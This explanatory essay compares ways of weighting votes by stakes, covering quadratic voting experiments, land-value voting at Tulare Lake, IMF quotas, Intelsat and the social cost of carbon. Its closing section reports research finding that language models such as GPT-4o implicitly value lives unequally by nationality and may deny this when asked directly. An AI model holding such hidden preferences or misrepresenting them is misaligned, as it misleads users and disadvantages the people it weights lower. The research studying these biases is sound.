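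Casella and Sanchez tested storable votes and quadratic voting on real political issues, where nobody knew the stakes in advance. In May 2016, they recruited 647 Californians online and asked them about four propositions that campaigners were preparing for the state ballot. These concerned bilingual education, immigration checks by the police, teachers' tenure and public votes on large infrastructure projects. Each person said how she would vote, then divided 100 points among the propositions to show how important each was to her.

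The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of the two methods. The storable votes group had one bonus vote each. The other group used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which each person could cast four votes with a weight of 1 each, three with a weight of 1.2, two with a weight of 1.5, or one with a weight of 2. These weights are close to the 1, 1.15, 1.41 and 2 that an exact square root would give. To make the choice matter, the researchers promised $250 to an organisation that supported any proposition that passed.

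Both methods produced the same four results as majority voting. To find out how often they might differ, Casella and Sanchez drew 10,000 simulated electorates from each group's answers. They scored each method on a scale from 0, for deciding at random, to 100 per cent, for always choosing the side with more points:

| | Storable votes group | Quadratic voting group |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a minority won at least once | 35% | 30% |
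| Average score of majority voting | 71% | 94% |
| Average score of the new method | 85% | 98% |

These figures are averages across four assumptions about how people use their votes. The improvements are encouraging, but the differences in average score were not statistically significant. When the simulations used people's actual choices, minority victories also lowered total points in 28 per cent of cases with storable votes and 36 per cent with quadratic voting. This was partly because people liked to concentrate their votes. In the quadratic group, 40 per cent chose the single heavy vote, although in theory it was the best choice for only 24 per cent.

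The experiment can't show whether these methods give more weight to people with larger stakes, because it measures welfare with the same 100 points for everyone. The immigration proposition would have required police to report undocumented immigrants to the federal authorities. A woman who feared that her husband would be deported might have given it 70 points, and so might a man who found it more interesting than teachers' tenure. The welfare score would treat their stakes as equal, so a method could reach 100 per cent even if it let people with little at stake overrule those with far more.

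Optimism used quadratic voting to divide real money among projects in its first round of funding. Voters allocated tokens to projects, and each project's share of the fund was proportional to the sum of the square roots of its allocations. This rule favours projects with broad support over those with a few large backers. If one voter gives 100 tokens to one project and four voters give 25 tokens each to another, both projects receive 100 tokens. But the first has a score of 10 and the second a score of 20, so the second gets twice as much money.

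In some versions of quadratic voting, a person's voting power is the square root of the number of tokens she owns. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* describes this as a way to limit the power of the wealthy. Someone with 10,000 tokens has only 100 times as much power as someone with one. But if she can split her tokens evenly among 100 accounts, each account has a power of 10, and her total power rises from 100 to 1,000. Somebody therefore has to check that each account belongs to a different person. In a vote on the dam, somebody would also have to decide which people downstream may have an account at all.

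## Who has measured stakes in practice, and what did the measures leave out?

Some institutions have already had to measure unequal stakes. Certain water districts in California measure them by the value of land, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, measures them mostly by the size of each member's economy. The satellite consortium Intelsat measured them by how much each member invested in the system and used it. The United States government has put a price on the harm that carbon dioxide does to people worldwide, but has never given foreigners a vote on its emissions.

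### Votes by land value

The Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District stored and distributed water for 193,000 acres of farmland in California. State law let only landowners elect its board, and each had one vote for every $100 of their land's assessed value. In the early 1970s, 77 people lived in the district, including 18 children. Most of the adults worked for the four companies that farmed 85 per cent of the land.

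A group of landowners and residents sued, arguing that the law denied them equal protection under the Constitution. A three-judge panel of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California (1972) upheld the law. The US Supreme Court then ruled for the water storage district by six votes to three in *Salyer Land Co. v. Tulare Lake Basin Water Storage District* (1973).

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the majority, gave two main reasons. The district had a narrow purpose, since it ran no schools, roads or police. Its work also affected landowners far more than anyone else, because it charged the cost of its projects to the land in proportion to the benefits. Unpaid charges became a debt on the land, so nobody had to pay merely because they lived there. Rehnquist thought the state could weight votes by land value because an owner's benefits and burdens rose with that value.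 Tenant farmers could bargain with their landlords for the right to cast the landlords' votes.

This reasoning is close to the proportionality principle, but it measures stakes by who pays. Justice William Douglas, in a dissent that two other justices joined, considered the people who might drown in a flood. One company, J. G. Boswell, had 37,825 votes, enough to choose most of the board, while 189 small owners together held 2.34 per cent of the farmland. The district had not held an election since 1947.

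In Douglas's account, when the Kern River flooded in 1969, the water would ordinarily have gone into Buena Vista Lake, but Boswell had a long lease on farmland there and wanted to plant it. The directors Boswell controlled set aside a proposal to send the water to Buena Vista, so it went into the Tulare basin instead. One of the people who sued, a resident named Ellison, had a house fifteen and a half feet below the crest of the flood but no vote, because he owned no farmland.

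Boswell's votes came from its land inside the district, and it used them to protect crops on land it leased elsewhere. A farm's assessed value may be a fair guide to how much its owner has at stake in the price of irrigation over many years, but it is a poor guide to the owner's stake in a single decision about where to send floodwater. The majority treated flood control as incidental to storing and distributing water, so this difference did not affect its conclusion.

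Equal votes would have caused a different problem, because the 59 adult residents could have outvoted the owners on projects that only the owners would pay for. The legislature could have weighted votes by land value when the decision was about irrigation charges and given residents votes when it was about floods, but it chose one measure for everything the district did.

Four years earlier, in *Kramer v. Union Free School District* (1969), the Supreme Court had rejected another attempt to give votes only to people with a stake. New York let people vote in some school elections only if they owned or rented taxable property, were married to someone who did, or had children in the public schools. Morris Kramer, a 31-year-old stockbroker who lived with his parents, met none of these conditions. The Court ruled in his favour by five to three.

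The majority in *Kramer* assumed, without deciding, that a state could limit a school election to those "primarily interested" in it, but found that the law did this badly. Under the law, a single man who rented a flat, paid no income tax and took no interest in schools could vote, while a grandparent who lived with relatives could not, however much the schools mattered to her family.

*Kramer* differs from *Salyer* partly because it concerned schools, which affect a whole community. But the Court also used a much stricter test in *Kramer*. New York had to show that the exclusion was necessary to achieve a compelling aim, while in *Salyer*, California could exclude residents unless doing so was wholly irrelevant to the law's aims. Ellison would have had a strong case under the *Kramer* test, because the law gave a vote to owners who lived far from the flood and none to him, though his house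 lay below it. By choosing the test, the judges largely decided how accurately the law had to measure stakes.

*Public Officials Represent Acres, Not People* (Myers, 1974) takes its title from a sentence the Supreme Court wrote in 1964, "Legislators represent people, not trees or acres." The Court later widened its exception to that principle in *Ball v. James* (1981), voting five to four to uphold a system of one vote per acre in an Arizona district that also sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people. Customers in Phoenix who owned no land in the district could not vote, though they had a stake in the price of its electricity.

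### Votes by economic size

Each member of the IMF has a quota, which largely determines its votes. The economist Raymond Mikesell, who wrote the first quota formula for the US Treasury in 1943, later recalled that his superior told him beforehand roughly what quotas the formula should give four countries. The United States was to get about $2.9 billion, Britain about half as much, the Soviet Union a little less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. The formula had to use national income, trade and holdings of gold and dollars, but Mikesell could decide how much each counted, as long as the results matched those targets.

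The members agreed the current formula in 2008. According to the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, a country's calculated quota share is

(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^k

Each component is the country's share of the world total. GDP, the value of what an economy produces, is weighted 60 per cent at market exchange rates and 40 per cent adjusted for differences in prices. Openness is the sum of the payments a country makes to and receives from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much its receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are its official holdings of foreign currency, gold and similar assets. A country with 10 per cent of world GDP, 5 per cent of openness, 4 per cent of variability and 20 per cent of reserves would score 5 + 1.5 + 0.6 + 1, or 8.1 per cent, before the last step.

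The exponent k is 0.95, which slightly favours small countries. If one country scores a hundred times as much as another, the exponent reduces the ratio to about 79 to 1. The IMF then rescales the shares so they add up to 100 per cent.

The formula leaves out population and barely counts how badly a country might need a loan. Variability was supposed to reflect that need, but a G20 note on reforming the formula reports the argument that it is a poor proxy for demand for IMF loans and mostly helps small and medium-sized open economies, many of them rich. The IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2026) explain that the same quota determines what a member must contribute and most of its votes, and guides how much it can borrow. A poor country in a debt crisis can contribute little, even though the conditions on its loan may determine which hospitals it keeps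 open, while a rich country that contributes a great deal may never need to borrow.

Members negotiate the actual shares rather than automatically adopting the calculated ones, and the present shares date from a review that finished in 2010. The United States has about 17.4 per cent of quotas and 16.5 per cent of votes. Its share of votes is lower because every member also receives the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5 per cent of the total.

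Any change in quotas requires 85 per cent of all votes, so the United States can block one by itself. The threshold was originally 80 per cent. The members raised it to 85, which preserved the American veto when the country's share later fell below 20 per cent.

As with the dam, a member's power over ordinary decisions can differ from its share of the votes. Suppose three members have 50, 25 and 25 votes. If a decision needs more than half of the votes, the largest member needs one partner, and the other two cannot win without the largest. Three combinations win. The largest member is essential to all three, and each of the others is essential to only one. A common index of power would therefore give the largest member 60 per cent of the power with 50 per cent of the votes. If decisions must be unanimous, all three members are equally essential, and the largest member's power falls to a third.

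*Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reports a similar pattern at the IMF. It cites Dennis Leech's 2002 finding that the United States had much more power than its share of the votes, and that its power index fell steeply as the required majority rose. The 85 per cent rule therefore makes it harder for the United States to pass its own proposals and easier for it to block those of other members.

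The latest attempt to change quotas shows how members' existing weights give them control over new ones. In December 2023, members with 92.86 per cent of the votes approved a 50 per cent increase in every quota (IMF, 2023). They must have included the United States, because all the other members together have only 83.5 per cent. But the increase also needed written consent from members with 85 per cent of quotas, and American consent depends on Congress.

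By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78 per cent of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States had not consented, and without it the total could not have exceeded about 82.6 per cent. In May 2026 the IMF extended the deadline for at least the fourth time, to 15 November 2026.

A month before that date, the IMF's steering committee was still asking members to speed up the increase, according to PressAfrik's *Dette, conflits et choc de prix* (2026).

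The delayed increase would not redistribute votes, because it would raise every quota by half and leave the ratios between them the same. Changing the ratios has proved harder. The members had promised to develop possible approaches to a realignment by June 2025, but they postponed the work and reduced it to "a set of principles to guide future discussions," according to the Bretton Woods Project (2025), a group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank.

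Under those principles, which the IMF published in April 2026, quota shares should better reflect countries' positions in the world economy, no review should change any member's share excessively, and the poorest members' shares need protection. The members have agreed to work on a new formula. In October 2026, The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026) reported that the IMF was exploring one that could raise Ethiopia's share.

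The IMF's 2008 quota formula had to produce results that were "broadly acceptable to the membership". This requirement makes agreement more likely, but it also lets members reject a measure because they dislike the votes it gives them. A member that thinks its quota is too small can complain only to the IMF's own governing bodies, where the members with the largest quotas have the most votes.

### Votes by investment and use

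Intelsat began in 1964 as a partnership to build and run communications satellites. Under the interim agreement (reproduced in the Philippine Supreme Court E-Library), members owned the satellites and voted in proportion to their contributions to the cost. The founders set each member's share using forecasts of international telephone traffic. Comsat, the private company that Congress had created to represent the United States, received about 61 per cent.

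The agreement also limited how far the American share could fall. Members who joined later could receive a combined 17 per cent at most, and everyone else's share would shrink in proportion. Comsat would therefore keep at least 0.83 × 61, or just over 50 per cent. Important decisions needed the votes of the largest member plus another 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat could block any such decision but needed support from other members to pass one.

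The founders had meant these terms to be temporary, and a conference to replace them opened in Washington in February 1969. By then Intelsat had 67 members, according to COMSAT (1969). A proposal in the *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969) would have adjusted investment shares periodically to match each member's use of the satellites. Without these adjustments, a member whose traffic grew quickly would come to rely on satellites that other members had paid for and controlled.

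The permanent agreement of 1971 adopted this idea. Intelsat would regularly recalculate each member's investment share from its recent use of the system, and base votes on the board of governors on that share. No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes, whatever its investment. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but at most three of the governors. A separate assembly gave each state one vote, but the board ran the system.

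The old voting weights helped decide whether Intelsat could adopt new ones. According to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series, the Intelsat agreement could take effect only when two-thirds of the member states had accepted it, including holders of at least two-thirds of the existing quotas. Comsat had more than half of the quotas, so the United States could have kept the interim terms in place by refusing to accept the agreement.

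The United States accepted a smaller share instead because it needed the other members' cooperation. An international telephone call by satellite requires a ground station at each end. European governments also wanted contracts for their own industries and could threaten to build rival systems. Comsat's share fell to about a quarter by the early 1980s and about a fifth by the late 1990s, as more countries joined and their traffic grew faster than America's.

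Use is easier to observe than welfare, and members had little reason to exaggerate it because a larger share meant a larger bill. But it measures only the stakes of people who already have a service. A country without a ground station used nothing, even though its people might have gained more from their first reliable telephone link than New Yorkers gained from another thousand circuits. Intelsat gave every member a small minimum share, which kept poor countries in the organisation without giving them much influence on the board.

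Some writers have proposed the Intelsat consortium as a model for governing AI, but it became a private company in 2001, and votes then depended only on ownership. A 1999 US Senate report had argued that no competitor in a mature satellite market should have the privileges of an intergovernmental body.

### A price without a vote

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide does. Governments use it to compare the benefits of cutting emissions with the costs. Economists model the damage in each future year and then discount it, so that later damage counts for less. If D_t is the damage after t years and r is the discount rate, the social cost is the sum of

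D_t / (1 + r)^t

over all the years in the model. At a rate of 2 per cent, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $13.80 today. At 3 per cent it counts as $5.20, and at 7 per cent as 12 cents.

The calculation therefore contains two sets of weights. The discount rate gives less weight to later damage. Counting global damage gives harm to foreigners the same weight per dollar as harm to Americans, while counting only domestic damage gives it no weight.

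American administrations have changed both the discount rate and whether the social cost of carbon includes damage abroad. In its general rules of 2003, the Bush administration told agencies to use rates of 3 and 7 per cent and consider only domestic effects, according to *New White House Guidance Moves 'Social Cost of Carbon' Metric*, an article by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide and rejected the 7 per cent rate for carbon. The first Trump administration disbanded the group of officials who produced the estimates and went back to counting only domestic damage. The Biden administration brought back the global count and later adopted a lower discount rate.

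| Administration | Whose damage | Discount rate | Dollars per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Everyone's | 3% | 42 |
| Trump, first term | Americans' | 3% | About 6 |
| Trump, first term | Americans' | 7% | About 1 |
| Biden, from 2021 | Everyone's | 3% | 51 |
| Biden, from 2023 | Everyone's | 2% | 190 |

These figures are all for a tonne emitted in 2020, but they are in different years' dollars, so the rise from $42 to $51 is only inflation.

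The table shows the effect of each choice separately. With the rate held at 3 per cent, leaving out foreigners cut the figure to about a seventh. KarmActive's *Federal Agencies End $190 Social Cost of Carbon Under Trump Executive Order* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found the same ratio. Raising the rate from 3 to 7 per cent then cut the figure to about a sixth of what was left. Together, the two changes reduced it from $42 to about $1.

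Both figures already counted foreigners, so the increase under Biden came from lower discount rates and newer models. With the older models, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 2.5 per cent raised the estimate from $51 to $76. Newer models of the climate and the economy raised it to $120 at the same 2.5 per cent rate, and lowering the rate to 2 per cent raised it to $190. Overall, the lower rates multiplied the figure by about 2.4 and the new models by about 1.6, though the newer estimates also handled discounting in a more complicated way.

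There are serious arguments both for counting only damage within the United States and for counting damage worldwide. American companies and consumers pay for American regulations, and their government answers to them. But the Obama administration argued that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, and that no country can solve the problem alone. If every government counted only the damage at home, each would ignore most of the harm it did, and Americans would suffer from other countries' emissions.

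Even the global figure, which includes poor foreigners, underestimates their losses. It adds up dollars, which creates the usual bias against the poor. The 2023 estimates also put a lower dollar value on a death in a poor country than on one in a rich country, because they scaled that value to national income.

The Heritage Foundation (2025), a conservative research institute, objects that the models are highly sensitive to their assumptions, and notes that the Obama administration's estimates for 2050 ran from $26 to $95. The objection is fair, and most of that range comes from the discount rate. But leaving the damage out of the calculation amounts to pricing it at zero. A federal appeals court made this point in 2008, when it told the Bush administration that the value of cutting emissions was uncertain but "certainly not zero."

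In January 2025, President Trump disbanded the officials' group again and ordered the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to consider eliminating the measure. His order, as quoted by the EPA, cites "logical deficiencies" and "a poor basis in empirical science". The White House then issued guidance telling agencies to estimate climate damage only where the law required it, do no more than the minimum, and count only domestic effects unless the law said otherwise, according to Argus Media. The administration also restored the 2003 rules on discounting, as the Environmental Data and Governance Initiative's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains.

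Often nobody put a figure on the stakes at all. Chemnick (2025) reports in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor* that the EPA proposed to repeal limits on power plants' emissions without putting a money value on the climate damage. In February 2026 the government repealed its climate standards for vehicles, and Trump said this would save $1.3 trillion. Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Says Climate Repeal Saves $1.3 Trillion. EPA Math Differs* (2026) that the official analysis put the costs of the repeal as high as $1.4 trillion. The government went ahead despite the unfavourable estimate because nobody's vote depended on it.

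### When a measure works against its authors

Intelsat is the best evidence that those who help choose a measure can lose power under it. The United States accepted a rule that tied votes to use, and its share fell from about 61 per cent to about 20. This was possible because shares changed regularly without a new vote each time, and because the other members had something valuable to offer or withhold. The United States also lost less than it appears, since it had agreed to pay for a smaller part of a much larger system.

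The IMF's formula would now also reduce the voting share of the major shareholders who agreed to it in 2008, but they still control whether it is applied. Emerging and developing economies produce 60 per cent of world GDP and hold 40 per cent of the votes, according to Boston University (2025), whose researchers think applying the formula "appears politically unfeasible". China still has a slightly smaller quota than Japan, though its economy is more than three times as large. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) attributes the deadlock to powerful countries that do not want to give up their share. If the IMF had recalculated votes every year, as Intelsat did, those countries would have needed 85 per cent of the votes to stop the change instead of 15 per cent.

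Salyer Land was one of the four large companies at Tulare Lake, where the voting rule measured stakes by land value. It had far more votes than any small farmer but very little power, because Boswell could still outvote it. It therefore joined residents who had no votes in challenging the rule, even though the rule seemed to favour companies like Salyer.

We can also apply the measures from all four cases to the dam. Suppose, as before, that each resident earns $50,000 a year and would gain $1,000, while each foreigner earns $1,000 a year and would lose $500. Suppose also that each resident's land is worth $200,000 and each foreigner's is worth $10,000.

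| What counts | For the dam | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land, at one vote per $100 | 14,000 | 300 | Passes |
| Income, the largest part of the IMF formula | 350,000 | 3,000 | Passes |
| Use of the dam's electricity | 7 | 0 | Passes |
| Everyone's gains and losses in dollars | 7,000 | 1,500 | Passes |
| Residents' gains and losses in dollars | 7,000 | 0 | Passes |
| Stakes | 14 | 30 | Fails |

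The five practical measures are all wrong in the same direction, because they count either money or something people need money to have. Measuring a different kind of use would change the result. If votes followed how much river water each person used, the three farmers might easily outvote the seven residents. An upstream official could defend either measure as a neutral record of use.

The people these measures left out had very different chances to object. Ellison lost, but he could take his case to the Supreme Court because he lived under the same constitution as the directors who flooded the basin. States that opposed Biden's estimates also went to court, and a judge in Louisiana briefly blocked the estimates before a higher court let the government use them again. A farmer in Bangladesh had to rely on Americans to argue that her losses should count, and she could not vote the government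 out when it stopped counting them in 2025.

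## Could a court, an expert panel or a machine be a neutral assessor?

The landowners at Tulare Lake, the IMF's largest shareholders and the officials who priced carbon all had an interest in how they measured other people's stakes. An obvious remedy is to give the job to a neutral outsider, but people can mean at least four things when they call an assessor neutral. They can mean that she has nothing to gain or lose from whether the dam goes ahead, that her method's errors don't consistently favour one side, that both sides accept her, or that people can see how she reached her figures, dispute them and make her correct them.

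An assessor can have some of these qualities without the others. A judge from a distant country has no stake in the dam, but she will underestimate the farmers' losses if she measures them at market prices. The foreigners may reject an unbiased computer program because the upstream state built it. Both governments may trust a retired diplomat even though he gives no reasons for his figures, so nobody can find his mistakes. An upstream engineer who wants the dam may still correctly calculate that a foreigner's weight should be 10.

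An assessor's bias makes the stake figures wrong. An interest in the outcome is a reason to suspect bias, but doesn't itself make the figures wrong. Letting people challenge the figures is a way to find and correct bias. The figures don't become more accurate because people accept them, but if the losing side doesn't accept them, it may ignore them.

### Fraser's case against powerful states and experts

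In *Abnormal Justice*, the philosopher Nancy Fraser asks how people should settle disputes about who counts as a subject of justice. She rejects two common answers. One is that powerful states and private elites should decide, as they did for much of the Cold War in what she calls smoke-filled back rooms. The other is that social scientists should decide by finding out whom each decision affects.

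Fraser objects to the first answer because social movements now dispute the borders that those states and elites took for granted, and demand a say in drawing them. She objects to the second because findings about who is affected depend on historical interpretations, social theories and moral assumptions, which are themselves in dispute. In an unjust society, mainstream social science may also share the blind spots of privileged people. She accepts that social knowledge is relevant, but doesn't want "justice technocrats" to have the last word. In her view, both answers rely on an authority that isn't accountable to political debate.

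The dam illustrates her point. A hydrologist can measure how far the river will fall. But suppose an economist values the foreigners' fishing at zero because they have no licences, and that they have none because a colonial government gave the fishing rights to someone else. Measuring the catch again would not settle whether he is right. Still, some disputes of this kind would not change the result. If one expert puts a foreigner's loss at 8 units and another puts it at 12, the vote goes against the dam either way.

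In Fraser's alternative, citizens' movements and public debate would raise claims about who counts, but they are not representative enough to speak for everyone and cannot make binding decisions. She therefore wants new global institutions, with fair procedures and elected representatives, that would respond to the public debate and settle each dispute for the time being. Because these institutions would set the ground rules for everyone, everyone should have a representative in them. Fraser (2009), in *Disputing the Methods of Justice*, leaves open whether they should be courts or parliaments.

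She sees that this may restart the regress, because somebody has to decide who takes part in deciding who counts. She doesn't find the objection convincing, because people already dispute the existing borders, which nobody chose democratically either. She would treat the paradox as a reason to design better institutions. She also considers the objection that fair debate is possible only in a society that is already just. Her answer is "good-enough deliberation", a debate that is fair enough to justify modest reforms, which make the next debate a little fairer, and so on.

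Including everyone stops the regress over membership, because there is nobody left to add, but not the regress over weights. Somebody still has to decide whether representatives should have votes by country, by population or by stake. Fraser's standard for justice, that people should be able to take part in social life as peers, includes no rule for weighting votes.

A world assembly might help with the dam for a different reason: almost none of its members would live near the river. But if it were setting a rule for all dams, many members would have an interest, since some countries lie mostly upstream of their neighbours and others mostly downstream.

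Fraser's process of gradual improvement could also make things worse, just as a foreigner's weight fell from 4 to 2 when the ten people voted selfishly on their own weights. Deliberation would be good enough in that case only if the foreigners started with enough weight to win, or if the debate persuaded some residents to vote against their own interests.

The foreigners might also have to prove that they belong in the debate. Fraser once favoured the all-affected principle, but gave it up because everything affects everyone to some degree. She now includes people who are subject to a governance structure that sets the rules for their dealings with each other. She defines such structures broadly enough to include bodies such as the World Trade Organization. But an upstream government could argue that it only builds on its own land and governs nobody across the border.

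### Courts and joint inquiries

States sometimes take disputes about dams to court. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work, citing the danger to the environment, and Czechoslovakia later diverted most of the river to run its part of the project alone. After Czechoslovakia split up, Slovakia took over the project, and the two countries asked the International Court of Justice to decide who was in the right. In 1997 the Court held that both sides had broken their obligations and told them to negotiate.

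The Court did well on acceptance, since it could hear the case only because both states had agreed. Its procedure also allowed for challenge, because each side could answer the other's evidence and the judges published their reasons, although neither side could appeal. It balanced the judges' possible interests by letting Slovakia appoint a judge for the case, because one of the permanent judges was Hungarian. Each of these two judges dissented from a major finding against the state he was connected with.

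But the Court asked what the treaty and international law required, not how much anyone had at stake. Two states can have equal rights under a treaty even when their people have very unequal amounts to lose. Judges who do have to consider stakes can also shape the answer by their choice of legal test, as the US Supreme Court did in the water-district cases.

A joint inquiry comes closer to measuring the stakes. Under the Espoo Convention, which European states and others signed in 1991, a government planning a project such as a large dam must notify any country where the project is likely to do significant environmental harm. The planning government has a reason to find no such harm. A country that receives no notice but believes it would be affected can demand information and talks. If the two governments still disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can put that question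 to an inquiry commission, even if the other objects.

The commission has three members. Each state appoints a scientific or technical expert, and the two experts choose a president, who may not be a citizen, resident or employee of either state or have dealt with the matter before. If a state refuses to appoint its expert, or the experts can't agree on a president, the head of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe can make the appointment. The three members decide by majority, so if each expert sides with the state that appointed them, the president has the deciding vote.

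Romania was the first to use this procedure. In 2004 Ukraine began to dredge a shipping canal through the Bystroe branch of the Danube delta, which is close to the Romanian border and is a major habitat for birds and fish. Romania asked for an inquiry that August. The commission consisted of a Romanian expert, a Ukrainian expert and the Dutch geographer Joost Terwindt, who was its president. In July 2006 they found unanimously that the canal was likely to do significant harm across the border.

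Ukraine's own appointee joined a finding against Ukraine, which is better evidence of an unbiased method than a two-to-one majority would have been. But the opinion came almost two years after Romania's request, although the convention gives a commission only two months, or four with an extension. Ukraine opened the first stage of the canal within days of the request.

The opinion also had limited effect. It was advisory, and its legal consequence was that Ukraine had to follow the convention's procedure by consulting Romania and giving it an environmental assessment. Ukraine didn't have to close the canal. In 2008 the convention's members found that Ukraine had failed to comply and agreed on a formal caution, but the dispute continued for years.

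The inquiry assessed whether harm to Romania was likely and significant, but had no remit to assess how much Ukraine would gain. In 2004 the canal offered Ukraine a route to the sea that didn't depend on Romania's. After Russia's invasion in 2022 threatened Ukraine's main ports, the Danube became a vital route for exporting grain, and Romania protested in 2023 about new dredging. Ukraine now had far more at stake, but an inquiry under the same rules would still have considered only the harm to Romania.

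In the dam example, an Espoo commission could find that the three foreigners faced significant harm. That would give their government a right to be consulted, but it wouldn't show whether each foreigner's weight should be 4, which lets the dam pass, or 5, which stops it.

### Panels of experts

Two international panels now assess artificial intelligence (AI), whose effects cross borders. The UN General Assembly created one of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government delegates. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must declare conflicts of interest.

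The panel reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of AI outside the military. It must write a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't tell governments what to do. The General Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate.

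The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in 2023. The British government asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair the report. About a hundred experts contribute. Some thirty countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers control the content. The report covers what general-purpose AI can do, its risks and how people might manage them, and doesn't recommend policies. The United States backed the first edition in January 2025 but not the second in February 2026.

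Both panels try to limit bias by drawing members from many countries, and both publish work that other scientists can criticise. They have had less success in gaining acceptance. The United States, which has the most powerful AI companies, voted against one and withheld its support from the other. It objected to the UN having such a role at all, so choosing different scientists for the UN panel would probably not have changed its position.

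Neither panel measures stakes, because both review the risks of AI in general and don't compare how particular people would fare under different options. The panels might report that automation threatens the jobs of call-centre workers. To turn that into voting weights, an assessor would have to specify a decision, such as whether to allow a certain product, and then estimate how much better or worse off each worker would be under each option. She would also have to compare a Manila worker's lost wages with a Chicago customer's lower bill. The scientists on the panels could supply some of the facts, but they aren't mandated to make the comparison.

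The choice of panel also depends on voting weights. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu has as much say as India in who sits on the UN panel. If governments ever gave such a panel the job of setting weights, those equal votes would already have helped determine the weights it set.

### Do language models value people equally?

A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, has no home on either side of the river. It can estimate thousands of stakes quickly, and anyone with access can ask it the same question many times. Like Harsanyi's impartial observer, it puts everyone's gains and losses on one scale. But that scale shows how the model ranks outcomes, not how much anyone would gain or lose.

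Researchers have tried to find out what these scales look like. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 and made them choose the one they preferred. They put each pair in both orders, to cancel out any habit of picking the first option. They then looked for numbers that would explain the choices. In their statistical model, an outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the chance that the language model chooses x over y is

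Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages are one unit apart and both variances are 1, for instance, the language model should choose the better outcome about 76 per cent of the time. Larger models fitted this pattern more closely, and their choices rarely went round in circles.

To compare lives, the researchers used outcomes with different numbers of people from different countries. They fitted a curve for each country, in which the utility of N lives is

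U(N) = a ln(N) + b

and calculated how many lives from one country had the same utility as a given number from another. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. Chinese lives ranked above American ones, and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. As Mazeika and colleagues note, the same model may deny any such preference when someone asks it directly.

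The ratio of ten to one could come from a strong preference between nationalities, or from a weak one in a model whose choices respond little to the number of lives. On this curve, saving ten lives instead of one adds as much utility as saving a hundred instead of ten. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the gap between their values of b. Suppose that gap is 0.5. If a is 1, the rate is about 1.65 to 1. If a is 0.217, which means the number of lives has less effect on the model's choices, the same gap gives a rate of 10 to 1. Both a strong preference between nationalities and a weak response to numbers would be serious faults in an assessor that has to add up stakes, but they would need different corrections.

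A more basic criticism is that the models had to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison with GPT-4o for all pairs of 11 countries. The ratings again favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but GPT-4o chose the neutral option for every pair when a five-point scale included one. The researchers concluded that the apparent values were largely a product of the test, although their own test averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on other kinds of preferences. When the models could answer that they had no preference or that it depended, they did so in 48.2 to 100 per cent of cases.

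This is a good reason to doubt that GPT-4o has a settled ranking of nationalities. It is less reassuring about using such a model as an assessor, because setting weights is a forced choice in which every foreigner must get some weight. An answer of "no preference" between a foreigner's loss and a resident's gain weights them 1 to 1, and the dam then passes by 7 to 3.

Newer models show similar patterns. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) applied the procedure to seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes included saving the lives of people of different nationalities. Rankings fitted to some of the choices predicted about 93 per cent of the held-out choices about nationalities.

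They also tested whether the models acted on these rankings. They asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, translations and reports on technical failures, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was on offer. Work for an outcome that the writer ranked highly won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, hardly better than chance. When the models were simply urged to try harder, their work won 76.8 per cent.

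So the models didn't seem to have an interest in the outcome, in the sense of working harder for results they ranked highly. But an assessor can do harm without a motive, because a biased ranking affects the vote directly if someone copies its figures into the voting rules. The model's developer may also have an interest, for example if the dam would power its data centres.

### A different answer in a different setting

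Even a biased assessor could be useful if its bias were constant, because people could measure it and correct for it. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether language models' biases are constant. They asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 50, such as preventing a death in one of seven world regions. They asked each question both on its own and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

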